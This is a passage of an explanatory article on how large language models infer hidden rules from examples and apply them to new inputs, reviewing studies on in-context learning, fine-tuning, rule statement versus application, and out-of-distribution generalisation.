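# Learning rules from examples in large language models: generalisation to new inputs and the difficulty of inferring the rule

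## Rules, examples and two ways a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. It learns from examples, not from programmed rules of arithmetic or French grammar. The examples come first from an enormous body of text during pretraining and later from smaller sets that its developers choose. Generalisation is its performance on inputs that appeared in none of those examples. Many tasks have a rule, meaning a function or procedure that fixes the correct output for every possible input. To generalise on such a task, the model has to work out the rule from the examples and then apply it to the new input. Researchers have spent several years trying to separate these two steps, largely because a wrong answer alone does not show which one failed.

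### A hidden rule

In a made-up arithmetic, the plus sign means "add the numbers, then add 5". A learner who does not know this rule sees two worked examples, 2+3=10 and 4+4=13, and is then asked for 1+6. The correct answer is 12.

"Double the sum" fits the first example equally well, since twice 5 is also 10. The second example rules it out, because twice 8 is 16 and the answer shown is 13. Someone who inferred doubling from the first example alone would answer 14 for 1+6, applying the wrong rule correctly, while someone who ignored the examples would answer 7.

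Two examples still do not logically determine the rule. "Triple the second number and add 1" also turns 2+3 into 10 and 4+4 into 13, but it turns 1+6 into 19, whereas adding 5 to the sum gives 12. Hardly anyone considers the tripling rule, because it ignores the first number and adding 5 is closer to ordinary addition. That preference comes from the learner, not from the two examples.

Rules of this sort are a standard test. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of nine altered arithmetics, one of which adds a constant to every result; with a constant of 5, 123+10 gives 138. The benchmark alters arithmetic because models have seen so many ordinary sums that they could pass an ordinary test from memory. Under the altered rules, a memorised answer is usually wrong.

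Working out "add 5" from the two sums is induction. Getting 12 from "add 5" and 1+6 is deduction. Philosophers use the words more broadly. They usually say that the premises of a good deductive argument guarantee its conclusion (all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal), whereas an inductive argument only makes its conclusion probable (most Greeks eat olives, Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* shows that textbooks disagree about how to distinguish the two. It rejects as too crude the common definition that deduction goes from the general to the particular and induction from the particular to the general. Its counterexample is an inductive argument that goes from particulars to another particular: each spider examined so far has had eight legs, so the next one will too.

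Like the spider-watcher, a language model that reads two sums and answers a third may go from the examples to the answer without forming a general statement. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, call this analogical reasoning and class it as a special form of induction. So a model can produce 12 without putting "add 5" into words, and possibly without having anything inside it that corresponds to that rule.

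Machine-learning definitions are more precise. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) defines reasoning as deductive if each intermediate step follows logically from the input and the earlier steps, and the final answer necessarily follows too (x ∪ r ⊨ y, where x is the input, r the steps and y the answer). Induction starts from a set of observed pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K), a space H of candidate functions from inputs to outputs, and a measure C of how complex each candidate is. The complexity measure replaces the common sense used above as grounds for ranking "add 5" ahead of "triple the second number and add 1". In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) test the two kinds of reasoning separately, giving the model the function itself in the deductive setting and only a few input-output pairs in the inductive setting. The inductive step is also called rule inference,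 and the deductive step rule application.

The same rule can be written in different ways. The sequence −1, 1, −1, 1 has the general term (−1)ⁿ, and Chen and colleagues point out that cos(nπ) is equally correct. The two formulas agree at every whole number n, so no further term of the sequence could distinguish them. By contrast, "double the sum" and "add 5" are different rules, because they give different results on the second example.

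### Learning in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. Fine-tuning changes these numbers by training a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task.

In supervised fine-tuning the developers supply finished texts and adjust the weights until the model finds those texts likely. The quantity they push down is the cross-entropy loss. For a text made of m tokens (words or pieces of words) s₁, …, s_m, it is

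loss = −(1/m) Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next. For the training text "2+3=10", what counts is the probability of "10" after "2+3=". At a probability of 0.5 that token contributes about 0.69 to the sum; at 0.99 it contributes about 0.01.

A model can reach low training loss without learning the rule. A model that has memorised a thousand sums can reach the same loss as one that adds 5, and so can a model that has learned a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the training inputs but is not the intended rule. Only testing on sums outside the training set can distinguish these models.

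In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempt at a problem, a program or a person scores it, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. In the hidden-rule example, an answer of 12 might score 1 and any other answer 0. Nobody has to write a worked solution, but the score does not contain the rule either, and an attempt that reaches 12 by luck scores the same as one that reaches it by sound reasoning.

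Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) generalises better. Chu and colleagues popularised the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" in 2025, based on synthetic tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) raises several doubts about the research behind that view: Chu and colleagues trained for a fairly short time, another group used training answers of uneven quality, and many groups worked with small or early models. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives the slogan some support. In its tests on new combinations of familiar parts, RL made models less likely to copy the combinations most frequent in training.

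The most direct challenge comes from Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, using the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families of open models. They suspected that earlier comparisons had given supervised fine-tuning too little data. Supervised fine-tuning improved greatly when they gave both methods the same number of correct attempts, and it matched reinforcement learning when they equalised the total number of attempts, right and wrong. When they also mixed data sources carefully, it outperformed reinforcement learning. They attribute these gains to larger sets containing more of the rare ways of solving a problem, which also work on new problems. If they are right, much of the apparent difference between the two training methods came from the number and variety of examples each had.

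### Learning in the prompt

The second way of learning, called in-context learning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a prompt gives the examples "2+3=10" and "4+4=13" and then asks for 1+6, a capable model may well answer 12. The learning lasts only as long as the examples remain in the context. In a new conversation without them, the model treats the plus sign as ordinary addition again. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

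A language model often learns different things from the same examples when it is fine-tuned on them than when they are in its prompt. A model fine-tuned on a sentence of the form "B's mother is A" can fail to answer "Who is A's son?", though models answer such questions easily when the sentence is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, studied this difference at Google DeepMind, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. They wrote facts in invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that pretraining could not help, and taught the same facts both ways.

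One experiment used an existing dataset of invented celebrities. The training sentences gave the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole training set in the prompt, the model scored close to the maximum. After plain fine-tuning it scored close to zero, because it preferred names it had seen as completions during training, whatever the question. The researchers then had a model draw inferences from the data in context and added those inferences to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on this larger set recovered most of the lost performance and in many cases beat in-context learning.

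Most of these tests concern facts, whereas a rule like "add 5" is a procedure. Lampinen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on a procedure, an invented operation on maths-like expressions that resembles taking a derivative. They used some combinations of its rules in training and kept others for the test. In-context learning did better again, most clearly when there were few examples.

Ghosh and colleagues got a different result with a different task. They wrote small artificial grammars that generate strings of symbols, showed a model up to 1,024 strings, and tested whether it then gave higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings that broke the grammar, some by only a small edit. They needed this relative measure because raw probabilities would not have been comparable between a fine-tuned model and one with a long prompt. Across 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion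 weights, fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, though a few models did nearly as well in context. The two methods did equally well on strings from another language, and both succeeded only if that language was close to the training language. Model size affected in-context learning but not fine-tuning.

I don't think the two studies contradict each other. One mostly tests whether a model can draw consequences from statements. The other uses small models and mostly tests whether they have learned a pattern. Changing the language is also more like changing the rule than like giving the model an unfamiliar input under the same rule.

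### Chains of thought and unfamiliar inputs

A chain of thought is the intermediate working that a model writes before its final answer. For 1+6, it might be "1+6 is 7, and 7+5 is 12", which is deduction in steps that a reader can check. The chain might also start by working out the rule from the examples, which is induction: "2+3 would normally be 5 and the example has 10; 4+4 would be 8 and the example has 13; both are 5 too high." Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering, may do both in a single reply.

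An in-distribution input is an unseen input drawn the same way as the training examples, like 1+6 for a learner who has practised on other single-digit sums. An out-of-distribution input follows the same rule but is of a kind the training examples did not cover, like 4,812+977 for the same learner. Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways, some much harder than others.

Writing out its steps does not guarantee that a model will generalise to unfamiliar inputs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analyse a model that writes a chain of thought and can look back over all of it. Such a model can fit its training data by relying on text that is irrelevant to the current step. This has almost no effect on accuracy for familiar inputs, but the shortcut fails when the irrelevant text changes. The model could have learned the correct rule, but training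 favoured the shortcut because it was simpler. Yang and colleagues address this by having the model solve each sub-problem in a separate context that excludes the distracting text.

### Never found, or not carried over?

Suppose a model has seen dozens of single-digit sums under a hidden rule that adds 5 to the ordinary sum. It gets new single-digit sums right, but answers 5,789 to 4,812+977, when the correct answer is 5,794. Perhaps the model never inferred the rule and was relying on something that works only for small numbers. Or perhaps it inferred the rule but failed to apply it to longer numbers. Stating the rule in the prompt should fix the error in the first case, but will help much less in the second.

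A language model can fail to apply a rule even when the prompt states it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive. The prompt told the model to assume the answer was yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew.

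Evidence for the first sort comes from tasks that mix pictures and text. In the examples analysed in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026), existing reasoning models answered wrongly because they had not worked out the rule behind the demonstrations. Models that stated the rule more accurately also answered more accurately, but this is only a correlation, and a stronger model would probably do better at both.

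Studies that directly compare inferring a rule with applying it disagree about which is harder for language models. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred rules almost perfectly in most cases but were weaker at applying them, especially when the rules were unusual. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already reported something similar in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, where GPT-4 proposed good rules but often could not apply them. O'Brien and colleagues found the reverse in a later and wider set of models, which followed stated rules easily but had difficulty inferring them from examples. However, they measured the two steps differently. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, also scored slightly higher with 512 examples and no stated rule than with the rule and no examples.

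## Inferring a rule and applying it: how the two are told apart

A model that gives the right output after seeing examples of a hidden rule may have inferred the rule and applied it correctly. It may also have worked from a wrong rule that happens to agree with the right one on that input. If the true rule is "add 5 to the ordinary sum", someone who believes it is "double the sum" still gets 1+4 right, because both give 10. Final accuracy therefore has two parts:

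accuracy = P(right rule) × P(right answer given right rule) + P(wrong rule) × P(right answer given wrong rule).

Suppose a model infers the right rule 60% of the time, and answers correctly 90% of the time when it has the right rule and 20% of the time when it has a wrong one. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Applying right rules perfectly would raise accuracy only to 0.68, while always finding the right rule would raise it to 0.90. Inference is therefore this model's bottleneck, meaning the step whose perfection would raise final accuracy most.

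A model's accuracy depends on r (how often it has the right rule), a (its accuracy with the right rule) and w (its accuracy with a wrong one). Making inference perfect would raise accuracy by (1 − r)(a − w), and making application perfect would raise it by r(1 − a). Inference is the bottleneck when the first gain is larger, which happens when r is below (a − w)/(1 − w). If wrong rules never give right answers, this condition becomes r < a, so the bottleneck is the step with the lower success rate. With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.875, so inference would still be the bottleneck for a model that found the right rule 85% of the time. If wrong rules gave right answers 60% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.75.

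All this assumes that each of the three quantities can change while the other two stay fixed, which is often doubtful. The rules a model already infers are probably the easier ones, and those are probably easier to apply too. Suppose the model above inferred every rule but applied the ones it now misses with only 50% accuracy. It would then reach 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, well short of 0.90. The formula also assumes that the model always has some rule, right or wrong, and several of the experiments below cast doubt on that.

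### Three ways to measure the steps

The simplest way to measure how well a model applies a rule is to state the rule in the prompt, so that any errors come from applying the rule or reading the prompt. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) reports that three models, including GPT-5.1, got between 74% and 90% of answers exactly right on questions from 11 subtasks when the prompt contained only the correct rules. Accuracy was lower with 100 rules in the prompt and lower still with 1,000, so some errors that look like poor application may come from difficulty finding the relevant rule. Researchers can also compare a model's performance when it is given the rule with its performance when it is given examples, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their altered arithmetics.

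To measure inference, researchers can have the model write its rule as a program or in another formal notation, then have a computer apply it to new inputs. This rules out mistakes by the model in applying the rule. The computer never sees the examples, so the rule must contain everything needed to produce the outputs. A wrong rule can still give correct outputs for some inputs, which is the w term again.

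A third design puts the same examples in two separate prompts, one asking for the rule and the other for the output on a new input. It needs no formal notation, and it can reveal cases where the model gives the right output without stating the right rule. But it relies on the model's ability to put a rule into words.

### Letting a program apply the rule

In their 2023 experiments, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 infer the rules and an interpreter, a program that executes rules, apply them. GPT-4 proposed up to five candidate rules from some examples. The interpreter ran each candidate on those examples and kept the one that explained the most examples. GPT-4 then revised this rule using the examples that the rule got wrong, for up to three rounds. The interpreter then applied the final rule to unseen inputs.

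The four kinds of task were working out which objects set off a machine, translating an invented command language from 14 examples, transforming lists of numbers, and transforming small coloured grids. On the invented language, the interpreter running GPT-4's rules got 93.3% of outputs right, compared with 61.7% when GPT-4 answered directly. The gains were smaller on the machine task (82.5% against 64.0%) and on lists (71.2% against 65.1%). On grids, the rules did worse than direct answers (18.7% against 33.1%).

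These figures count individual outputs. Qiu and colleagues also measured task accuracy, the share of tasks in which every unseen output was right. They reasoned that a learner with the rule should solve all the examples of a task. On the invented language, 61.7% of GPT-4's direct answers were right, but no task had all its answers right. When the interpreter ran GPT-4's rules, every output was right in 85% of the tasks.

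*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* then tested whether GPT-4 could itself apply the rules it had inferred. Performance dropped on all the tasks, and accuracy on the invented language task fell from over 80% to almost zero. Prompting it to work step by step did not close the gap.

The set-up partly explains GPT-4's "phenomenal" performance. In the machine task, GPT-4 only had to label each object as triggering the machine, not triggering it, or undetermined. In the invented-language task, it wrote its rules in a grammar notation that the researchers had chosen. For lists and grids, it had to describe the rule in free text, which a language model then translated into Python, and it scored lowest on these two tasks. GPT-4 also tended to patch a failed rule with an exception rather than replacing it, for example by changing "remove the value 2" to "remove the value 6 if it is there, otherwise remove 2".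 As a result, a first guess that was far off usually stayed wrong.

Cheng and colleagues used a similar design, called SolverLearner, a year later and drew a stronger conclusion. In their method, the model sees eight examples and writes a Python function, which a Python interpreter runs on the test questions. They call the interpreter an "oracle" because it applies the function without mistakes, so any shortfall from a perfect score comes from inference. When the prompt states the rule instead, any shortfall comes from application. Comparing the two shortfalls therefore compares r with a.

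Their best-known task is two-digit addition in unfamiliar number bases. Base 8, for instance, has only the digits 0 to 7, so 7+1 is written 10. The table gives the share of sums that two models from early 2024 or before got right in each test.

| Base | GPT-4, base stated | GPT-4, own program | Claude 3 Sonnet, base stated | Claude 3 Sonnet, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
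| 9 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |

GPT-4 scored 100% in every base when it had to work out the base and write a program, and its programs also scored 100% in every version of the other three tasks, on word order, map directions and ciphers. When the prompt stated the base, it scored between 55% and 82% outside base 10. On these figures, applying the rule is clearly harder for GPT-4 than inferring it. Claude 3 Sonnet showed the reverse in base 8, getting 71% of the sums right when the prompt stated the base and none when it had to work out the base and write a program. GPT-3.5 was in between, inferring base 16 perfectly but almost always failing on base 11.

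The prompts also specified the kind of rule to look for. They described the task as adding two numbers "the base of which is unknown" and asked the model to determine the base. One of the sums in the prompts is 76+76=174. Since 6+6 is twelve and the last digit shown is 4, eight was carried into the next column, so the base is 8. Anyone who knows that the rule is a number base can solve the problem from this one sum. Without that knowledge, "add 22 to the ordinary sum" fits just as well, because 76+76 is ordinarily 152. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that the task becomes overwhelmingly complex unless the search is restricted to bases. GPT-4's near-perfect scores therefore show that it could pick the right rule from a small, named family, but they are much weaker evidence that it could find a rule of an unknown kind.

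The application scores also have problems. In the map task, the model had to give the coordinates of objects in a room from directions such as "the chair is to the east". Even with the usual convention that north is up, GPT-4 scored only 0.12 with the rule and no examples, but a perfect 1 after eight examples. The examples probably showed that an object "to the east" stands halfway along the east wall, which the instructions had not stated. If so, the low score came from an incomplete rule, not from a failure to apply it. Cheng and colleagues also left chain-of-thought prompting out of the comparison, although it is known to help models apply rules.

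Another of their tests avoids both problems. They gave GPT-3.5 and the Python interpreter the same correct code for adding in each base and had both work out the sums. Python was always right, while GPT-3.5 got 93% right in base 10, 64% in base 16 and 15% in base 11. GPT-3.5 was therefore weak at applying the rules, however the prompts affected the other comparisons.

### Lending one model another's rules

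Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, tested models of the same period on some of the same kinds of task and reached a conclusion closer to the opposite view. They read through the errors that models made when reasoning step by step, and found that wrong rules accounted for 65% of the errors on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about how two family members are related, and 81% of the errors on base-16 addition.

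Zhu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues disagree about base 16 partly because they define a rule differently. For Cheng and colleagues the rule is the base, so a model that knows the base but gets a digit sum wrong has failed to apply the rule. Zhu and colleagues define a rule as any reusable intermediate step, including a digit sum such as 5+A=F (A stands for ten and F for fifteen), so they count the same mistake as an error in the model's rules.

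In the Hypotheses-to-Theories method, the model answers up to 2,000 training questions, stating each rule as it uses it. The researchers keep the rules that occur often enough and appear often enough in correct answers, and put this library into the prompt for the test. For GPT-4, the library raised accuracy from 50.6% to 64.3% on the family puzzles and from 57.4% to 78.4% on arithmetic. To check whether the library merely showed the model what sort of rule to use, the researchers replaced the rules' conclusions with random ones, and accuracy fell to 9.9% and 23.7% respectively.

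Since the library is plain text, one model can use another's. Swapping libraries comes closer than most experiments to changing only r. On the family puzzles, GPT-3.5 scored 21.2% without a library, 37.6% with its own and 48.4% with GPT-4's. On transformations of number lists, it scored 28.1% without a library, 46.6% with its own and 58.0% with GPT-4's. Zhu and colleagues concluded from the list results that the difficulty "lies more in induction than deduction". That seems right for GPT-3.5 on that task, but GPT-4 scored 76.1% with its own rules, so GPT-3.5 evidently lost accuracy in applying the rules too.

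GPT-4's rules barely helped GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, because it kept falling back on decimal arithmetic. It scored 20.8% without a library, 24.1% with its own rules and 23.7% with GPT-4's better ones. A different style of prompt, which splits the problem into smaller questions, let it make more use of GPT-4's rules and raised its score from 20.5% to 32.2%. The model's bottleneck on unfamiliar arithmetic was therefore different from its bottleneck on lists.

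### Right answers without the right rule

So far a right answer under a wrong rule has been an occasional accident. In some experiments it is close to the normal case.

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked models for rules and predictions separately. The inputs are short lists of digits, and the rules are simple operations such as adding, copying or swapping positions. For example, the rule [A, B, C] → [B+C, B+C, C] turns [3, 4, 7] into [11, 11, 7]. Given five examples with lists of three digits, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and gave the right output for a new list 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%. Nearly every model was better at predicting outputs than at stating rules in most forms of the task. The gap was small when the researchers presented the lists as everyday problems, where both scores were low.

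The accuracy formula gives an estimate of the size of the effect. If GPT-4o had the right rule only in the 41% of cases where it could state the rule, and always applied it perfectly, it would still need to be right in at least 46% of the remaining cases to reach 68% overall. For Claude 3.5 the figure is over 60%.

One explanation is that a correct prediction is easier to reach by luck than a correct statement of the rule. Li and colleagues tested this by altering one example so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tasks, and they concluded that correct predictions were no easier to guess. The result shows that the predictions depended on the examples, but the two tasks may still differ in difficulty, since a stated rule must be right for every position and value, while a prediction has to get only one list right.

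Their explanation is that models reason from neighbouring examples. If the examples include [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7], a model can slightly adjust that output to answer [3, 4, 7] without using a general rule. To test this, they varied how far the examples were from the test input. With lists of five digits and five examples, GPT-4o got 84% right when every digit in every example was within 1 of the corresponding digit in the test input, 66% with random examples, and 49% when every digit differed by more than 1.

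GPT-4o also did better on inputs close to ones it had already solved. Li and colleagues took the tasks where it had answered the test question correctly and tested it on other inputs under the same rule. When it worked from examples close to the original input, it got over 90% right on inputs within 1 of the original, but only about half right across the whole range. A model that had inferred the rule would have done equally well everywhere, but one with no grasp of it would get almost nothing right far from the examples, because there are too many possible lists to guess. Getting half right fits better with a partial rule, or with the right rule in some tasks and none in others.

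Li and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to write down the rule before applying it, and this made its predictions worse. On list questions, accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, while the share of correctly stated rules stayed at 46%. Presumably the instruction stopped GPT-4o from using whatever had been giving it right answers without a rule. The formula's quantities did not vary independently in this experiment, because a prompt meant to help with the rule changed how often the model was right without it.

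Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a text adventure called HERO'S JOURNEY. The player has to defeat a guardian with the right weapon, which a hidden rule determines from the guardian's class and role. In one version, the class determines the weapon's size and the role determines its colour. In four of the eight tasks, the rule determines which item to obtain, and in the other four it determines an extra step and when to take it. The researchers chose the earlier adventures described in the prompt so that together they give enough information to identify the rule, which many older tests did not ensure.

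The player can try again after a failure, up to the number of attempts that blind trial and error would need. The main score therefore combines success with speed. Winning at the first attempt earns 1, winning at the second of five possible attempts earns 0.375, and winning at the last earns 0. A separate prompt asks for the rule in words, and another model marks the answer. That model agreed with human markers about as well as the human markers agreed with each other.

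GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.93 for play and 0.60 for stating the rule on the size-and-colour task. On a task where one role overrides the normal rule, Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 for play and zero for stating the rule. People did not show this pattern, averaging 0.78 for play and 1.00 for stating the rule on the override task. Across tasks, the correlation between the two scores was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models. Only seven people took part, two of them linguists, so the human figures are a rough guide. The models' replies were limited to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and the two proprietary models were their makers' smaller ones.

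Zheng and colleagues looked for the source of the unexplained wins by varying how many of the informative adventures the prompt contained. On most tasks, scores rose until the adventures were just sufficient to determine the rule and then levelled off, as expected of a player who infers it. On the task where the guardian's class decides whether the role governs size or colour, scores peaked with too few adventures and then declined. That curve followed the one they calculated for a player who picks at random among the weapons already mentioned, which often works when the list is short.

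They also compared playing the game with naming the right item or procedure. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.10 lower in play on the item tasks and 0.27 lower on the procedure tasks. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.20 lower in play on the item tasks but 0.11 higher on the procedure tasks, where it could learn from failed attempts. Applying a rule in a game takes more steps than computing one output, and a model can identify the right weapon but still fail to carry out the steps to fetch it in the right order.

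The closest comparison with people is *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), which reuses an earlier psychology experiment in which people learn what a made-up word such as "wudsy" means. Participants see small sets of objects that differ in size, colour and shape, say which ones are wudsy, and then learn the correct answers. Of the 112 rules that define such words, 34 need only "and", "or" and "not" (blue or small, but not both), and 78 also depend on the other objects in the set (the same shape as a yellow object).

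The researchers gave language models the same sequences in words and compared accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when a learner has seen most of the evidence. GPT-4 got 98.7% right on the simpler rules, against 93.2% for people, and 73.7% on the rules about other objects, against 79.2% for people. In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its current rule each time before labelling the objects, and the researchers converted its rules to code to check them.

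GPT-4's labels for the simpler rules were now 93.4% correct, still as accurate as people's. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the simpler rules, and for none of the rules about other objects. Many of its wrong rules were good approximations. When the true rule excluded only non-blue circles, GPT-4 gave "rectangle or triangle", which fits 93% of the labels. When the true rule was "blue or small", it gave "small triangle or rectangle", which fits 70%. A Bayesian program with built-in logical operators, fitted to human answers in earlier work, found 82.4% of the simpler rules and 22.7% of the others.

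People may also rely on approximations, so these results don't show that GPT-4 differs from them. Loo and colleagues compared models with people more closely by fine-tuning Gemma-7B, a small open model, on people's answers. The fine-tuned model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in how people labelled new sequences of objects, more than the Bayesian program did, including many of their mistakes. When they trained the same model on correct labels, it was 92.7% accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of that variation, which suggests that learning the right rule is different from learning as people do.

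### Is the stated rule the one the model uses?

Every measurement that asks a model for a rule in words depends on whether the stated rule matches the one the model applies. Loo and colleagues tested this by applying GPT-4's stated rule to each object and comparing the result with the label GPT-4 gave it. The two agreed 96.3% of the time for the simpler rules and 95.5% in a sample of the others. Loo and colleagues take this as evidence that the stated rule and the labels have a common source inside the model.

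GPT-4 wrote the rule and then the labels in the same reply, so the labels may have agreed with the rule because they followed from the text it had just written. It was also slightly more accurate when it didn't have to state a rule, at 98.7% against 93.4% on the simpler rules and 73.7% against 68.7% on the others. GPT-4o showed a similar but larger effect in the experiment with digit lists. This suggests that asking for a rule can change how a model answers, so the high agreement is weak evidence of what GPT-4 does when it isn't asked for one.

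Agreement can also be much lower. The extreme case is the invented language in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, where GPT-4 could hardly apply the grammars it had written. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) tests the same thing in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A model or a person states what percentage of an object must be recoloured before it counts as having the new colour, and the researchers check whether later judgements are consistent with that threshold. Unlike people, the models don't follow the rules they state.

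A stated rule might also be just one of several that the model could equally well have produced. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines this for Qwen3-8B on a task with hidden rules about triples of numbers. The researchers took 100 rules that the model had announced and had it respond ten more times from the same point in each conversation. On average, 81.6% of the new responses agreed with the original, and in 88 of the 100 cases the original matched the majority. So the announced rule is usually the model's most common one, but a model can consistently state a rule that does not govern its answers.

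The opposite error may also occur, where a model has learned more than it can put into words. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) tested models on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out how an unfamiliar language behaves from a few translated pairs. Models that wrote down a rule and then revised it themselves often did worse than when they answered the question directly. The paper suggests that putting an insight into words discards small but important details, and that each revision loses more. This remains a plausible guess, because the same tests suggest that models are also distracted by proposing, applying and correcting a rule in one long context.

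People also have difficulty stating the rules they use. When researchers in the original psychology experiment asked participants to describe their rules, the descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules the participants seemed to be applying. If the same holds for language models, scores for stated rules underestimate r, and some of the correct answers that seem to come without a rule come from one the model could not state. This makes it harder to explain why accuracy in the digit-list experiments falls on inputs far from the examples, because a rule the model had but could not state would still work on those inputs.

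## What counts as a new input

In the digit-list experiments, an input was new when its digits lay far from those in the examples. In other experiments, an input was new because it was longer than the training examples or used unfamiliar symbols. Researchers call all of these inputs "out of distribution", but a model can handle one kind and fail on another, and the failures have different causes.

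Suppose training inputs come from a probability distribution P and test inputs from a distribution Q, and let f be the rule, so that f(x) is the correct output for the input x. For example, a model trains on sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, with every pair equally likely under P. The hidden rule adds 5 to the ordinary sum. The table lists five tests for this model.

| Test | How it differs from training | Question | Correct answer |
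|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen inputs from P | Q is the same as P, but the question is not among the training examples | 37+12 | 54 |
| A removed region | P gives zero probability to a set of inputs, and Q covers only that set | 47+52, after training without any pair in which both numbers are between 40 and 60 | 104 |
| Longer or deeper inputs | P stops at a certain size, and Q lies beyond it | 4,812+977 | 5,794 |
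| New wording or symbols | Q contains the same problems in another notation | CD+EB, with A to J standing for 0 to 9 | GJ |
| A different rule | The correct output is g(x) instead of f(x), and Q may equal P | 23+41, after new examples in which the plus sign adds 8 | 72 |

A learner that knows f and applies it without mistakes passes every test except the last, where it wrongly answers 69 because knowing f doesn't help it find g. It has to infer g from the new examples, so the last test is a test of rule inference, and a model can fail it while handling unfamiliar inputs perfectly. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of generalisation tests for language models, similarly distinguishes a "covariate shift", which changes the inputs, from a "label shift", which changes the correct output for a given input, and a "full shift", which changes both.

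*A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) reports an experiment on puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of shapes. One rule was left out of a model's training. The model's average accuracy was 92.6% on puzzles with the same rules as in training and 47.0% on puzzles with different ones. The model was not a language model, and the comparison does not measure performance on longer or rarer puzzles under a familiar rule.

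The symbol test can accidentally become an inference test. A model given CD+EB without a key has to work out that C stands for 2. *Semantic Deception* (2025) avoids this by putting a dictionary in every prompt, followed by a sum of three to five digits in invented symbols, so the model only has to translate and add.

### What a high score guarantees

A model's error rate on Q is the total probability, under Q, of the inputs it gets wrong. If no input is more than c times as likely under Q as under P, then

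error on Q ≤ c × error on P.

A model that errs on 0.1% of inputs from P may therefore err on half the inputs from a Q that makes the inputs it gets wrong 500 times as common. When the test inputs come from a region removed from training, or are longer than any training input, P gives them zero probability, so no finite c exists and a perfect score on P guarantees nothing about accuracy on Q. Success on Q then depends on which rule the learner prefers among those that fit the training data, just as a preference for simplicity favoured "add 5" over the tripling rule.

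György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that models meant to reason should be right on every well-formed input, which is called exact learning. The highest error rate over all possible Q equals the error rate on the single worst input, so a model that meets this standard passes every test that leaves f unchanged. They say that a learner has learned a statistical shortcut when its worst-case error is as high as that of random guessing. This definition is broader than the usual one. A model that adds correctly but always miscopies one digit in one very long sum has a worst-case error of 100%, so it would count as using a shortcut even though its rule is right.

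### The same problems, drawn differently

Much of language models' reputation for failing out of distribution rests on two older experiments. In the first, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole text and returns a label without writing any intermediate steps. Each problem gave some facts ("Alice is smart"), some if-then rules ("If smart, evil") and a query, and BERT had to judge whether the query followed. Problems had up to 30 adjectives, 120 rules and six steps of reasoning.

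The researchers generated problems in two ways. The "rule-priority" method picks facts and rules at random, then computes the answer. The "label-priority" method first randomly assigns true or false to each adjective, then picks facts and rules consistent with those values. Either method can produce any problem in the space. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of reasoning steps.

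| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

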